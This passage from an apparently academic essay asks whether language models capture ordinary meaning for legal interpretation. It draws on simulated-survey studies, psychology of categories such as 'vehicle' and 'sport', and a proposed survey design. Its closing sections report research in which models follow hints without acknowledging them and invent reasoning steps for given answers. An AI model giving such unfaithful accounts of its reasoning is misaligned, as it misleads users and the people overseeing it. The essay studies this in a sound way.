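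Arbel concludes that the models mostly sound like consumers, but at least five of eight results would favor consumers by chance 36% of the time. The separate ratings are also inconclusive. On enforcement, the models' average was close to the laypeople's. On consent, it was about halfway between the laypeople's and the professionals'. On fairness, the models gave lower ratings than laypeople and came nearer to the professionals, but the two human groups had not differed significantly. Only 56 laypeople took part in the original survey, so their averages are also imprecise. It is unclear who the professionals were, because Arbel places them at Harvard and Yale law schools in the main text but calls them clerks in California courts in a footnote.

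The profiles moved six of the eight models slightly closer to the laypeople, by about 0.3 points on each rating, but did not significantly change the models' distance from the professionals.

### The right direction at the wrong size

Arbel's other two studies repeat experiments in which researchers changed one detail of a story and measured how people's ratings changed. Each model run was a new session with only one version of the story, so the model could not adjust its answer to fit another version. Arbel counted a replication as successful if the models' ratings moved in the same direction as people's.

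The first experiment concerns negligence. Under US law, people are negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Courts and textbooks often explain this with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss the accident would cause. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave 99 people stories about accidents, varying whether 10% or 90% of others took the precaution and whether it was worth its cost. How common the precaution was affected their ratings far more than whether it was worth its cost.

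In the second experiment, by Sommers, a customer buys something to earn reward points and plans to give it away. The shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to him, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when told that lie.

| Change in the story | Rating | Effect in people | Average effect in models |
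|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence, 21-point scale | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence, 21-point scale | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| The lie is about points, not the product | Consent, 1 to 7 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| The lie is about points, not the product | How much the lie mattered, 1 to 7 | 0.85 | 1.40 |

The effects run in the same direction for models and people in all four rows, and for most individual models. Six of the seven models in the negligence study responded more to common practice than to cost, and seven of the eight in the consent study reproduced each of Sommers's two effects. The effects differ in size, however. Models responded about twice as strongly as people to common practice and about four times as strongly to cost, while their effect on consent was only a third as large.

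People may respond to cost more than Jaeger's small study could detect, as Arbel suggests, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between people and models. The 95% interval for the human effect runs from −0.35 to 2.56, well below the models' 4.41. Arbel's other suggestion, that the models learned from legal texts to give weight to cost, fits the results better. The effect of cost was even larger, at 6.75, when the models answered without profiles, in their usual role as assistants.

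Arbel argues that models have absorbed lay reasoning because their answers shift in the same direction as laypeople's, whereas a model reciting legal doctrine would put cost before custom and treat the more important lie as the greater threat to consent. The argument is reasonably persuasive for negligence but weaker for consent. Arbel also cites a summary of US tort law under which consent is ineffective if the lie concerned the essential character of what the person agreed to, so a model could have learned from legal writing that such lies are special. It could also have learned the results from the original articles, published in 2020 and 2021. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing its own answers but don't erase what it learned in training, and Arbel concedes that some leakage is possible.

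Models can get the direction of an effect right and still reach the wrong verdict. When the assistant lied about the points, people's average consent rating was 4.72, above the midpoint of 4, so they leaned towards thinking that the customer had consented. The models' average was 2.42, close to a clear no. Arbel speculates that safety and ethics training lowers the models' consent ratings. A judge who asked these models whether ordinary people would see consent in this case would get the opposite answer from the one Sommers's participants gave.

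A matching average effect also does not show that the answers were spread in the same way. Without profiles, the models gave the highest possible rating for how much the lie about points mattered in about 73% of runs. Profiles reduced this to 42%, which left more room for disagreement, but the answers did not necessarily vary in the way people's do.

Arbel accepts that the models are better at showing "what tends to matter" than how much it matters, but some legal tasks only require knowing what matters. One of Arbel's examples is a regulator who wants to know whether the words "made from natural fruit" mislead buyers of a juice with artificial flavours. The regulator could show some simulated buyers the front label and others the full list of ingredients, and compare their answers. A model that reliably predicts the direction of an effect could help with that comparison, but not with estimating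 how many real buyers the label misleads.

Arbel's main example, *Leonard v. Pepsico*, poses a harder question for models. The judge had to decide whether any reasonable person would have taken a television advertisement offering a fighter jet for Pepsi points as a serious offer. Arbel thinks a simulated survey might have made her less confident that nobody would. But the survey would have had to estimate how many people would read one advertisement that way. Arbel's best evidence, the negligence and consent experiments, supports the models mainly on whether changing a detail would make a given answer more or less common.

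## Why equal yes-rates can come from different concepts

Reproducing the spread of people's answers is a harder test for a model than reproducing only the majority's verdicts. The spread gives information about borderline cases, where different ideas of a vehicle lead to different answers. But several quite different states of opinion can produce the same spread, and yes-rates alone do not show which one did. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1970s by asking people to sort objects into categories, often more than once.

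### What the spread of answers rules out

Suppose one speaker thinks that a vehicle must have an engine and another thinks that it must carry someone. Both would call cars and trucks vehicles, so those answers can't show which concept a speaker holds. They would disagree about a horse-drawn carriage, which has no engine, and a drone, which carries nobody. In Tobia's survey, 75% of respondents accepted the carriage as a vehicle and 19% accepted the drone, so carrying people probably mattered more to most of them than having an engine.

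Comparing a model's answers with the majority's is enough to catch a model that requires an engine, but comparing yes-rates can reveal subtler mistakes. In the survey, 32% of respondents said yes to skateboards and 15% to roller skates. The majority rejected both, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model that treated the two alike because both have wheels and carry one standing person could match the majority on each and still miss that difference.

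Matching yes-rates is a much stricter standard than matching majority verdicts. A model that gave the majority's verdict on all 25 of Tobia's objects in every run would still have yes-rates that differed from the human ones by 19.6 percentage points on average, about as much as his dictionary users' answers did. To reduce that difference to 5 points, a model would have to say yes less often to the bicycle than to the moped, and far less often to the canoe than to the golf cart, as people do. Many mistaken concepts of a vehicle would fail that test, which is a good reason to prefer it.

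### Two objects at 50%

The electric wheelchair and the canoe divided the respondents most evenly, with yes-rates of 51% and 45%. The table shows six ways both rates could be exactly 50%, and what each would imply about the two objects together, a repeat of the survey, and the truck.

| Why each object gets 50% | Yes to both | Yes to only one | Same answer about the canoe when asked again | Yes to the truck |
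|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people have a broad definition that covers both, and half a narrow one that covers neither | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half have a definition that covers only the canoe, and half one that covers only the wheelchair | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People have firm views on each object, but the two views are unrelated | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone is unsure and decides each object separately | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
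| Everyone hesitates between the broad and the narrow definition, and applies one of them to both objects on a given day | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone answers at random | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 25% figure comes from multiplying the two yes-rates, 0.5 × 0.5, which is correct if a person's answer about one object is independent of their answer about the other. If the same disagreement decides both answers, the same people accept the canoe and the wheelchair, so half of everyone asked says yes to both. The yes-rates are identical in all six rows.

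No single column separates all six rows either. When answers split evenly and 25% of people say yes to both, they could have firm but unrelated views or be unsure, and only repeating the survey would distinguish the two. The truck question distinguishes random answering from uncertainty. Nearly all of Tobia's respondents said yes to the truck, which rules out random answering, the last row.

For any two objects with yes-rates p and q, the share of people who accept both is at most the smaller rate and at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. For the wheelchair and the canoe, this share could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, with 23% expected if the answers are unrelated. Every respondent judged all the objects, and 73 people are enough to tell 45% from 23%. The individual answers would therefore show how much the two groups overlap, but nobody has published them.

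In *Violations of the Local Independence Assumption in Categorization*, Zee, Storms and Verheyen (2014) studied whether people answer similarly about similar things. According to Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, people in that study tended to count both roller skates and skateboards as vehicles, or neither. If Tobia's respondents did the same, nearly all of the 15% who accepted roller skates also accepted skateboards. If their answers were unrelated, only about 5% accepted both. A model could match the yes-rate for each object without reproducing the connection between people's answers.

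### How often people change their own answers

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged to the category. The categories included "vehicle", and the students judged every pair twice, in separate sessions. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about typical members of a category, such as chairs for furniture, and about items unrelated to it, such as cucumbers. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about these.

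Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) report in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* that, on average, 17% of the students' answers went against the majority for that item, and 12% of answers had changed after a month. In a 2006 replication by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, the figures were 19% and 10%.

These pairs of numbers show that shared uncertainty alone cannot explain the disagreement. Suppose each person has the same probability m of giving the minority answer to an item on any occasion. A person's two answers then differ with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least m because m is at most one half. If shared uncertainty explained all the disagreement, at least 17% of answers should have changed in the 1978 study and at least 19% in the replication. Fewer did, so some people must have held steady views that differed from other people's. Students who remembered their earlier answers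 would also have lowered the figures, but few can have remembered hundreds of answers for a month.

The same reasoning divides disagreement into two parts. If person i says yes with probability pᵢ, and P is the average of these probabilities, then

2P(1 − P) = 2 × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 × variance of pᵢ.

The left side is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. The first term on the right is the chance that one person's answer changes when the question is repeated, and the last term measures stable differences between people. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants changed their answers about borderline items up to 22% of the time. If an item divided people evenly, two of them would disagree 50% of the time. If each person's answer changed 22% of the time, the other 28 points would come from stable differences. Much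 of the disagreement would then come from people being unsure, and much from their having different definitions.

### Darts, hiking and two ideas of a sport

Stable differences can arise in two ways. People may use the same criterion but set different thresholds, as when one person calls a woman tall at 175 cm and another only at 180 cm. Or they may use different criteria. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, call the first vagueness and the second ambiguity. They looked for both in the answers of 250 psychology students at Leuven, who had judged 24 items for each of eight categories.

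Their statistical model places every item on a scale according to how well it meets the criteria for the category, and places every person on the same scale according to how much that person demands. In its usual logistic form, the probability of a yes is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ))),

where β is the item's position, θ is the person's cut-off and α sets how sharply the probability rises as an item passes the cut-off. An item exactly at a person's cut-off gets a yes half the time. If everyone uses the same criteria, one set of β values fits all the answers. A mixture model allows the sample to contain hidden groups, each with its own β values, and estimates from the answers alone who belongs to which group. To avoid inventing groups, Verheyen and Storms used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra set of values.

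One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so the students apparently shared criteria for those words and differed only in their cut-offs. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three.

| Category | Sizes of the groups |
|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | One group each |
| Sports | 51% and 49% |
| Tools | 54% and 46% |
| Insects | 72% and 28% |
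| Fish | 79% and 21% |
| Sciences | 46%, 31% and 23% |

The students split almost evenly over what makes something a sport. One group paid more attention to whether an activity has rules and takes place indoors, while the other went mainly by physical effort. Hampton and Passanisi report that the rules group accepted darts, chess and billiards around 80% of the time but hiking only 40% of the time, and that the other group showed the reverse pattern.

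If the reversal was exact, the yes-rate for the whole sample would be 0.51 × 80% + 0.49 × 40%, or about 60%, for darts, and 0.51 × 40% + 0.49 × 80%, also about 60%, for hiking. Hiking and darts were indeed next to each other when Verheyen and Storms ranked the 24 activities by how many of the 250 students accepted them as sports. A researcher who saw only the yes-rates would conclude that the two were equally doubtful sports. A language model could reproduce both rates with a single vague concept of sport that none of the students held.

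The joint answers to this one pair of activities would barely reveal the groups. If answers to the two activities were unrelated within each group, 32% of students would accept both, compared with 36% if there were no groups. Verheyen and Storms could find the division because the same students also differed over chess and billiards. Showing that two people use different criteria requires a pattern of answers from each person across several items.

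The groups had much in common. The two groups' positions for the 24 sports correlated at 0.91, and even for fish, where the groups differed most, the correlation was 0.73. Verheyen and Storms concede that their method may impose separate groups on a continuous range of opinion. The students may all have known that sports tend to involve both effort and rules, but weighted these features differently that day. Vehicles were not among the eight categories, so the study doesn't show whether the canoe is more like a tomato, over which people seem to differ in their cut-offs, or more like darts.

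Verheyen and colleagues later tested whether people stay in their groups. Sixty students judged 132 items in six categories twice, about a month apart. Three categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were made up for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. About 16% of answers changed for the ordinary categories and 19% for the others. Every student changed at least one answer about tools.

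When the researchers applied the mixture model to both sessions, 73% of the students changed group for at least one of the six categories. For sports, 14 of the 59 students who had changed any answer also changed group. Some of these moves may be errors, because the model assigns each person to a group based on only 20 or 24 answers. But the result suggests that the same person can use a rules-based idea of sport in March and an effort-based one in April. This corresponds to the row of the table in which everyone hesitates between two definitions. A single survey cannot distinguish that case from a population permanently divided into groups with different definitions.

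The difference could matter to a court because legal context can sometimes resolve a disagreement over criteria, whereas a disagreement over cut-offs usually leaves the judge with the choice that Hart described. Suppose a statute funds "sports" to improve public fitness. That purpose gives a judge a reason to prefer physical effort to rules as the criterion, and so to include hiking rather than darts, but it doesn't determine how strenuous an activity has to be.

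### How many ideas of a finch

"Sport" and "vehicle" are notoriously vague categories. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for variation in the meanings of much plainer words. They recruited 1,799 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person one target, either an animal such as a finch or a US politician. Participants answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

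The researchers sorted the participants into clusters with similar answers. Their method favors few clusters and adds one only if doing so predicts the answers better, allowing for as much noise as people showed in their own repeated answers. With about 100 participants per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a technique that ecologists use to count species. In its basic form the estimate is

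S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. Many clusters with a single member suggest that further sampling would turn up more. If 100 people formed ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. Using a refined version, the researchers concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist for common nouns. In a further experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?", and the number of clusters was similar.

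Marti and colleagues report that two randomly chosen people agreed 50% of the time on average, and only 33% of the time for some words. But if a question has two possible answers and a share p of people say yes, the chance that two people agree is p² + (1 − p)², which cannot fall below one half except by a trivial amount in a finite sample. The 33% figure must therefore be a mistake or measure something other than simple agreement, so the study's clusters are better evidence.

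Even so, a court would seldom care about the differences these clusters describe. Two people who disagree about whether a seal is graceful will still point to the same animals when asked to pick out the seals. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have disagreed about the word for the feature, such as "interesting", rather than about the animal or politician. The number of clusters depends on which questions the researchers asked, and would probably rise with more questions. The study does establish that people can agree about what a word applies to while disagreeing a good deal about what those things are like.

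Hampton and Passanisi tested that connection between extension and intension directly. In one of their studies, 30 students in Sicily rated how typical 12 items were of each of six categories, and how important 12 features were for belonging to it. Twenty-seven repeated the ratings a week later, and the researchers kept the data of 20. On both tasks, people's ratings were closer to their own from the other session than to other people's. Across five samples, pairs of people who gave similar ratings to the items did not also give similar ratings to the features.

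If two students can rank the same sports in the same order while disagreeing about what matters in a sport, a model's agreement with people about objects is weak evidence of which features the model relies on. This makes it hard to infer a rule from a pattern of classifications. However, Hampton and Passanisi's measure depends on what people say is important, and people may not know which features guide their own judgments.

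### Graded scores for a concept with sharp edges

A graded answer need not mean that the category has blurred edges. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, asked people to rate how good various examples were of categories with exact definitions, such as odd and even numbers. People rated some numbers as better examples than others, even though every whole number is either odd or even and they surely knew it.

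A psychologist who had only the typicality ratings might have concluded that oddness comes in degrees. A yes-or-no survey would have avoided this mistake, since nearly everyone would presumably accept every odd number as odd. So typicality ratings and yes-rates measure different things, even though they often rise together. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the probability of a yes generally rose smoothly with an item's typicality. But there were systematic exceptions. For example, people rated bats as moderately typical birds but hardly ever classified them as birds.

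Any graded score from a language model raises the same difficulty. If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the bicycle, the figure might reflect how often people accept bicycles as vehicles, how good an example of a vehicle a bicycle is, or merely how often the two words appear together. These measures would differ for bats and birds. Tobia's respondents also distinguished typicality from membership, so a match between the model's yes-rates and the survey's is evidence against the typicality explanation, provided that the list includes enough objects for which the two differ, as they do for the bat.

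### Whose concept a yes-rate describes

Judges usually describe ordinary meaning as though it belonged to one person. Justice Kavanaugh, whom Tobia quotes, has written that the question is how "an ordinary user of the English language" would read the words. But a survey's percentages may not describe any one user. In the Leuven data, someone equally doubtful about darts and hiking would have been close to the sample average but unlike the typical member of either group.

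Average ratings can also be highly reliable when individuals agree only moderately. In studies from the 1980s that Hampton and Passanisi summarise, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that two people's ratings of how typical items were correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, while average ratings had a reliability above 0.9. These findings are consistent because, if every pair of people correlates at r, the reliability of an average over k people is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.4, averaging over twenty people gives a reliability of 0.93. A model that correlates at 0.9 with such an average has captured a real pattern in the group's ratings, but one that is stable because it averages over people who differ considerably.

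The average still has some merit as a representative of the group. If every two people's answers correlate at 0.4, each person's answers correlate with the average of a very large group at √0.4, or about 0.63. A model that reproduced the average exactly would therefore agree with a typical person more closely than another person would. A judge who had to rely on one set of answers would do better with that model's than with a randomly chosen citizen's, or quite possibly with his or her own.

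A single model's probability is harder to interpret. If a model learned to predict text from a population with two camps and has no information about who is writing, it should give "yes" a probability equal to the average of the camps' yes-rates, weighted by each camp's share of the population. For darts, that average is about 0.6. A model that learned one vague definition, rather than the two that people use, could also give 0.6. Later training may move the probability away from any rate in the population, as seems to have happened with the models that answered nearly every legal question the same way in each run.

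Repeated sampling can't show which of these is true, because researchers usually make each run independent. If GPT-3.5 had answered yes half the time for the canoe and half the time for the wheelchair in Engel and McAdams's hundred runs, any pairing of canoe runs with wheelchair runs would have produced about 25% yes to both. That would hold whether the human answers came from two camps or from general uncertainty. The hundred runs resemble a hundred people who are all unsure in the same way, but McCloskey and Glucksberg's figures show that real people aren't like this.

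### Predicting an answer and having the concept

Suppose a model accurately predicted the yes-rate for every object. Whether it would then have the human concept of a vehicle depends partly on what having a concept involves, and there are good arguments on both sides.

Part of knowing a word is knowing where its speakers agree on its use and where they don't. Someone who thought that all English speakers call a canoe a vehicle would be missing something about the word, however firm his own definition. On this view, a model knows what there is to know about how people apply "vehicle" if it predicts that they divide over canoes, have doubts about bicycles and almost all agree about trucks. Requiring something more inside the model would hold it to a standard that nobody applies to people. *Avoiding Conflict* notes that behaviour, such as judgments of similarity between words, is the only evidence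 about concepts that researchers can obtain, and that matching behaviour does not guarantee identical concepts. But that is as true of two people as of a person and a model. Hampton and Passanisi's results imply that many people who sort objects alike would not share concepts if sharing a concept required giving the same weight to the same features.

The other side can point out that people can have a concept without predicting others' answers well, and can predict those answers well without having the concept. Marti and colleagues asked their participants, after each question, how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The participants guessed about two-thirds almost every time, though the true share ranged from hardly anyone to about 80%. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared expected to be in the majority. These are competent speakers who know what a finch is, yet they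 are poor at predicting what others will say about finches. Respondents in the insurance survey were overconfident in much the same way, so accurate prediction can't be a requirement for having a concept.

Someone can also predict how people apply a concept without understanding it. Verheyen and Storms made their data available for download, so a clerk who had never thought about what makes something a sport could look up how many Leuven students accepted chess as one. He would predict the result perfectly without understanding sports any better. Predicting a judgment also differs from making one. "Half of people would call a canoe a vehicle" is a claim about people, and it can be true even if the speaker has no opinion about canoes. Someone who says that a canoe is a vehicle makes a claim about the canoe and should accept what follows from it, for instance that a rule against vehicles at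 least appears to cover canoes.

The clerk's method fails for any activity that is not in the file. To predict the yes-rate for a sport invented last year, he would have to consider how strenuous it is, whether it has rules and how much each of these matters to different people. If he did that well for many unfamiliar activities, it would be strange to insist that he did not understand the word. He might still refuse to use it as the students do, just as an anthropologist can understand a community's concept of unclean food, and say which foods it covers, without avoiding those foods herself. Predicting new cases successfully is good evidence of this kind of understanding, which is all a court needs from its source if it wants to know how the public reads a statute.

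Someone can understand how others use a word without following that usage in their own answers, and this matters in practice for language models. GPT-3.5 came closer to the human rates with Engel and McAdams's best belief prompt than when asked for its own verdicts, so those verdicts did not reflect what it had learned about English speakers' doubts. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT for this kind of verdict in his question about the trampoline.

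## Tests that go beyond yes-rates

A model that has people's concept of a vehicle should do more than match their yes-rates on a published list. It should grade objects as people would even when nobody has surveyed them, respond as people do when a rule's purpose changes, reproduce how one person's answers relate to each other, and give answers consistent with what its own classifications imply. Researchers could test all of this with ordinary survey methods, and a failure would show which uses of the model a court should avoid.

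### What a shared concept predicts

A model that shared the human concept would make errors about as small on objects and terms absent from published surveys as on those the surveys cover, including for objects people disagree about. A sharp rise in errors would be evidence against a shared concept, as would yes-rates that merely copied those of the most similar familiar object. A prompt developed for "vehicle" should also work unchanged for a new term, such as "structure" in a planning rule.

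One study gives some reason for optimism about how models handle unfamiliar objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and asked it for the word each one described. It produced the exact word about 80% of the time when the prompt contained one worked example, and about 89% of the time with 24. A description is therefore often enough for a model to work out what kind of thing somebody has in mind. But all these objects already had names, and the task did not test whether the model could judge if a doubtful object belonged to a category.

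Another test is to change the rule's purpose. In experiments by Struchiner and his colleagues, purpose affected people's judgments about whether a rule had been violated, but GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed when Engel and McAdams gave a different reason for the park ban. If a model has the human concept, its answers should change for the same objects as people's do, in the same direction and by similar amounts. A model that lowered every score equally whenever the prompt mentioned a rule would fail this test, even if its average score was right.

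One person's answers also tend to hang together. Suppose 40% of people call a pedal boat a vehicle and 50% say the same of a hot-air balloon. If the answers were unrelated, 20% would accept both. If 32% do, the correlation between the two answers is

(r − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) = 0.12 / 0.245 ≈ 0.49,

where p and q are the two yes-rates and r is the share who accept both. A model can take this test by judging every object in a single session, or by estimating what share of the people who accept the pedal boat also accept the balloon. Correlations close to the human ones would support a shared concept. Correlations near zero throughout would suggest that the model treats each object separately, and correlations near 1 that it applies a single rule more rigidly than people do.

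Two studies of other tasks suggest that this may be hard for models. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgments of sentences were fairly close to people's, but the pattern of similarities across items was more alike between groups of people than between models and people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the first words that people and models associated with a cue word. People gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per cue, compared with 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 for three models at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the first two models' averages to 33.8 and 27.5, but their answers became less typical of people's.

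Finally, tests can check whether a model's other answers fit its classifications. A model that classifies a delivery drone as a vehicle, but answers no when asked whether a ban on vehicles even appears to cover it, has only part of the concept. The model's consistency should be judged against that of people, who are not fully consistent either. Many people would agree that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, yet hesitate to call a car seat furniture.

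*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar failures. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify, generate and edit examples of the concept, and all seven models often failed. These models are now old, and newer ones may fail less often. The result still shows why a good definition of "landscaping", such as the one ChatGPT gave Judge Newsom, is weak evidence that a model can apply the word.

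### A design for "vehicle"

One experiment could test most of these predictions. It would use 40 objects that are not on Tobia's list. Half would be real, such as a cargo bicycle, a pedal boat, a wheelbarrow and a ride-on lawnmower. The other half would be invented and described in a sentence, such as a motorised platform that follows its owner and carries the shopping. The invented objects are needed because a model's training data may include thousands of passages that call a lawnmower a vehicle or contrast it with one. A small pilot survey would check that people disagreed about at least half of the objects, so that easy cases don't dominate the score.

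The researchers would divide 1,200 people into three groups of 400. One group would judge whether each object is a vehicle. The other two would read the rule "No vehicles in the park" and judge whether each object counts as a vehicle under it. One of these groups would be told that the council adopted the rule to reduce noise, and the other that it wanted to prevent collisions with pedestrians. Whether the rule forbids an object is a different question, as Fuller's memorial truck shows, so people and models have to be given the same wording.

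In a group of 400 people, a yes-rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A 15-point effect of purpose would be easy to detect. With 73 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 8.3 points, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

Before the survey began, the researchers would choose the model versions, the settings and several wordings of a direct prompt and a belief prompt. They could use Tobia's published data to choose the prompts but could not change them afterwards. They would then publish the models' predictions, as Bafna and colleagues did for their Baltimore survey. Reporting the results for each wording separately would show how much they depended on the form of the question. Changes in form had often reversed models' verdicts on the insurance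 disputes.

A month later, the participants would judge the objects again. This retest would separate people's uncertainty from stable disagreement and provide a benchmark for predicting individual answers. The model would see each person's answers about 20 objects and predict their answers about the other 20. Suppose that guessing the majority's answer was right 72% of the time, people repeated their own answers 85% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time. The model would have achieved (80 − 72)/(85 − 72), or about 62%, of the improvement over the majority's answer that people's own second answers provide. The retest is a benchmark rather than an upper limit, because a very good predictor could beat a person who wavers. A model that did no better than the majority's answer would show no ability to use some of a person's judgments to predict the others.

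Scoring would go object by object. If the model predicts a yes-rate m and n people give a yes-rate h, the gap is m − h, and sampling error alone would produce gaps with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)/n) if the prediction were exactly right. For m = 50% and n = 400, a gap of more than 4.9 points would be unlikely to arise by chance for any one object. Across 40 objects, even a perfect model would exceed that kind of limit about twice. To estimate the model's own typical error, E, the researchers would subtract the part that sampling explains:

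E² = average of (m − h)² − average of h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

If the root-mean-square gap was 8 points and the yes-rates were spread like Tobia's, E would be about 6.7 points with 73 people per object and 7.8 points with 400. The model's result is slightly worse with the larger survey only because sampling error accounts for less of the gap.

The effects of purpose need their own score, as this invented example illustrates.

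| Object and rule | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, silent electric board; noise rule | 45% | 57% | 35% |
| Fast, silent electric board; collision rule | 70% | 57% | 80% |
| Loud petrol cart, slower than walking; noise rule | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Loud petrol cart, slower than walking; collision rule | 60% | 70% | 50% |

The average error is about 11 points for Model A and 10 for Model B, so this measure barely distinguishes them. But Model A's answers don't change with the purpose at all, while Model B's change in the right direction and by nearly twice as much as people's do. A court couldn't use either model's percentages as they stand, but it could use Model B to identify which objects the purpose affects.

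The researchers should also ask some judges to predict the yes-rates. They should then fit a simple formula based on wheels, engines and carrying capacity to Tobia's data. If the judges or the formula predicted the new answers as well as the model did, a court would gain little from the model. If the model did much better, its remaining errors would be easier to accept.

### Why a model's stated reasons cannot settle the matter

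Asking a model why it calls a canoe a vehicle would be simpler, but its answer may not reveal its rule, or intension. The model might say that a canoe carries people from place to place. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and a persuasive explanation need not be faithful. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Luo and others in which models drew on earlier cases to write explanations of legal terms such as "landscaping", and performed about as well as human experts. Explaining how courts have read a term is useful, but it is different from explaining why the model classified a trampoline as it did.

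The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve models that write out their reasoning, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged it in its reasoning 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. The rate was only 53.9% for hints that encouraged deferring to someone else's answer. For example, a lawyer might mention in the prompt that she thinks a trampoline is not landscaping, and the model might adopt her view but justify it entirely by the meaning of the word.

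These percentages are approximate because they depend on the method used to decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. But the weaker models' explanations are unreliable by any reasonable method.

A model's final answer may leave out influences that its reasoning acknowledges. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its preliminary reasoning, which many products hide or shorten. In another 11.8%, it never acknowledged the hint. The final answer therefore mentioned the hint in about a third of cases.

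Written reasoning seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this, and another in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. A model can say whether a canoe is a vehicle in one word, without reasoning through the question, so its reasons for that answer are probably among the least dependable. Even plausible reasoning can be made up. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had invented steps to support an answer it had been given.

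*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can also change from run to run. If a model's answer in one run is that a canoe is a vehicle because it carries people, and in another that it is not a vehicle because it has no engine, neither explanation describes the model's general rule.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and used five models, some of them also among the 18, as the observers. Their score is

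(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

For instance, if an explanation raises the observers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, the score is 8/30, or 27%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it would decide neighbouring cases.

However, most of the information did not come from self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 2 to 4 points. An outsider who could think of a sensible reason could therefore provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Roughly 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 refused to swerve a car into four women to save four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene,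 but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Researchers can check stated reasons more directly by measuring what a model's choices depend on. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller version made choices on behalf of imagined people, such as which of two cereals a character from a novel would prefer. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the model reported. The correlation was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model, and about 0.7 for both after training in self-report. A similar study of "vehicle" could vary wheels, engines and passengers across many invented objects and compare the estimated weights with the stated ones.

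People's explanations are imperfect evidence too. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that people, like models, name only some of the causes of an answer. People may also not know what guides their own judgments, which was a problem with Hampton and Passanisi's feature ratings. If a model and people give the same reasons, they could therefore simply both be giving the conventional explanation. Stated reasons are more useful as predictions. If a model says that a canoe is not a vehicle because it has no engine, a researcher can test that reason by asking it about a horse-drawn carriage, which has no engine either.

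### What internal representations add

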